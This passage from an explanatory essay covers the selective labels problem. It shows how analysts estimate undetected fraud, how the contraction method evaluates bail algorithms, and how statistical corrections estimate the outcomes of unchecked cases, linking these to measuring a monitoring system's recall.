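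They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They estimated that about 10% of large public US companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%.

The result depends on the assumptions. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators detected fraud at 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies.

| Assumption | Share normally detected |
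|---|---|
| Both groups committed fraud equally often, and scrutiny exposed all of it | 33% |
| Scrutiny exposed only three-quarters of the fraud at Andersen's clients | 25% |
| Two of every nine detected cases at Andersen's clients were not fraud | 43% |
| Andersen's clients committed fraud 1.5 times as often | 50% |

Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that even close scrutiny may miss some frauds, so they treat their estimate of undetected fraud as a minimum. Other companies probably also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which would make the normal detection rate even lower.

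The other two possibilities would make the true detection rate higher than a third. A new auditor may prefer to blame a predecessor for doubtful accounts, and so label some debatable decisions as misconduct. Andersen's clients may have been less honest than other companies, perhaps because a lax auditor attracted them, though Dyck and colleagues argue that they were no less honest.

Records from before the collapse cannot fully settle this dispute, because a lax auditor can make fraud both more common and harder to detect. Suppose that 9% of Andersen's clients committed fraud and a third of those frauds were detected, while 6% of other companies committed fraud and half of those frauds were detected. Both groups would have had a recorded fraud rate of 3%.

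### Using lenient judges to evaluate a stricter rule

Differences between judges can help with the selective labels problem in bail cases, where courts observe outcomes only for released defendants. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which starts with the most lenient judge's decisions and uses an algorithm to choose more defendants to detain.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of several judges. The most lenient judge releases 900, of whom 120 fail to appear for trial. A stricter judge releases 700, of whom 80 fail to appear. To find out whether an algorithm could do better than the stricter judge, an analyst would:

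1. take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released;
2. rank them by the algorithm's estimate of risk;
3. remove the 200 with the highest risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them;
4. count how many of the remaining 700 failed to appear.

If 56 of the 700 defendants failed to appear, the lenient judge and the algorithm together release as many people as the stricter judge, with 24 fewer failures to appear. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because all 700 defendants were actually released.

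The result is for the algorithm combined with the lenient judge, and the algorithm alone may perform differently. Suppose the algorithm alone would have released 30 of the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed. Nobody knows how those 30 would have behaved, so the algorithm's own total could differ from 56 by up to 30, which is enough to erase its advantage. Contraction also cannot evaluate a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

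Contraction works only if the judges have comparable caseloads. If the lenient judge mostly handled minor charges, the algorithm's low failure rate might be due to the defendants rather than its predictions. Random assignment makes caseloads comparable on average. Without it, the analyst can compare only judges who sit in the same court at similar times, and has to assume that the remaining differences in their caseloads don't matter.

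The same data also narrow the range of the stricter judge's recall, the share of would-be absconders whom the judge jailed. Based on the judge's own records, recall could be anywhere from 0% to 79%, because none, some or all of the 300 jailed defendants might have failed to appear if released. But the lenient judge's similar group contained at least 120 people who would fail to appear, and at most 220 if everyone the lenient judge jailed would also have done so. Ignoring chance, the stricter judge's recall is therefore between 33% and 64%.

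With more judges, an analyst could try to extrapolate to a judge who releases everyone. Suppose a third judge releases 800 defendants, of whom 96 fail to appear. Going from 700 releases to 800 adds 16 failures, and going from 800 to 900 adds 24. If the last 100 releases added another 24, the total would be 144 and the strictest judge's recall would be 44%. If they added 32, the total would be 152 and recall would be 47%. The two estimates are close because the most lenient judge left only 100 outcomes unknown.

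An organisation that reviews only flagged cases would instead start with its most sensitive monitor, the one that flags the most cases. It could review everything this monitor flags, then use the verdicts to see which violations less sensitive versions would have caught. Violations that the most sensitive monitor didn't flag would stay hidden. Extrapolation is also harder than in the bail example, because this monitor may leave 99% of cases without a verdict.

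### Models of the cases nobody checked

Statistical models can also estimate the outcomes of cases that nobody checked. Many build on a model that the economist James Heckman published in the 1970s. It uses one equation for who gets checked and another for the outcome, and allows unrecorded factors to influence both. For example, a doctor might order a test because a patient looks ill, but no database records how the patient looked.

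Cook used a simpler model to correct the measured accuracy of a classifier that had selected its own test cases. He assumed that each case's score and its underlying tendency to be positive followed a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. With this assumption, the selected cases are enough to estimate both the classifier's accuracy and the share of positives in the whole population.

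In one set of simulations, Cook kept the higher-scoring half of 1,000 cases. The classifier's true AUC was 0.830, but estimates from the selected cases averaged 0.719. The correction raised the average to 0.830. When a different classifier with extra information had selected the cases, the correction raised the average only from 0.683 to 0.779 and made individual estimates much more variable.

Cook drew the simulated data from the distribution that the correction assumes, and real violations may not follow it. Since the flagged actions in worlds A and B can have identical scores and verdicts, a correction based on them would give the same recall estimate for both worlds.

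Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) add outside knowledge to a model of this kind in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*. They divide a patient's risk into a part that depends on recorded features and a part that does not. A patient's chance of being tested rises with total risk, but can also depend on other factors, such as access to healthcare. They add two constraints to this model.

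The prevalence constraint uses public health statistics to fix the share of the whole population that has the disease. The expertise constraint assumes that some features affect the decision to test only through the patient's risk. For example, a doctor might consider height only to the extent that it changes a patient's risk of cancer. If so, the relationship between height and testing shows how strongly doctors respond to risk, and their decisions provide information about the patients they did not test.

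Balachandar and colleagues tested the constraints on 200 simulated datasets. Each constraint generally made the model's estimates more precise and accurate than they were without constraints. The simulated patients followed the model's equations, so this test does not show how the model performs when those equations are wrong.

They also applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and about 3% of those who had one were diagnosed with breast cancer. The model's risk estimates predicted cancer diagnoses, and its estimates of who got tested were consistent with known public health policies.

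The estimated total depends largely on the prevalence constraint. Tested women with a diagnosis made up about 1.5% of the whole group. Balachandar and colleagues set overall prevalence at 2%, so cases among untested women would make up about 0.5% of the group, or roughly 1% of the untested women. Raising the assumed prevalence by a fifth, to 2.4%, would nearly double the estimated risk among untested women, to about 1.8%. The rest of the model is mainly useful for estimating which untested women have the highest risk.

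Schubert and colleagues found reversed risk scores among untested emergency patients. A model with an unrecorded factor could in principle account for this, but its estimates would depend on how common and influential that factor was among untested people.

If the organisation in the running example knew the prevalence, it could also tell whether it was in world A or world B. Cancer researchers can take prevalence from national statistics, which include many cancers found outside the study. An organisation watching for a new kind of violation usually has no such statistics.
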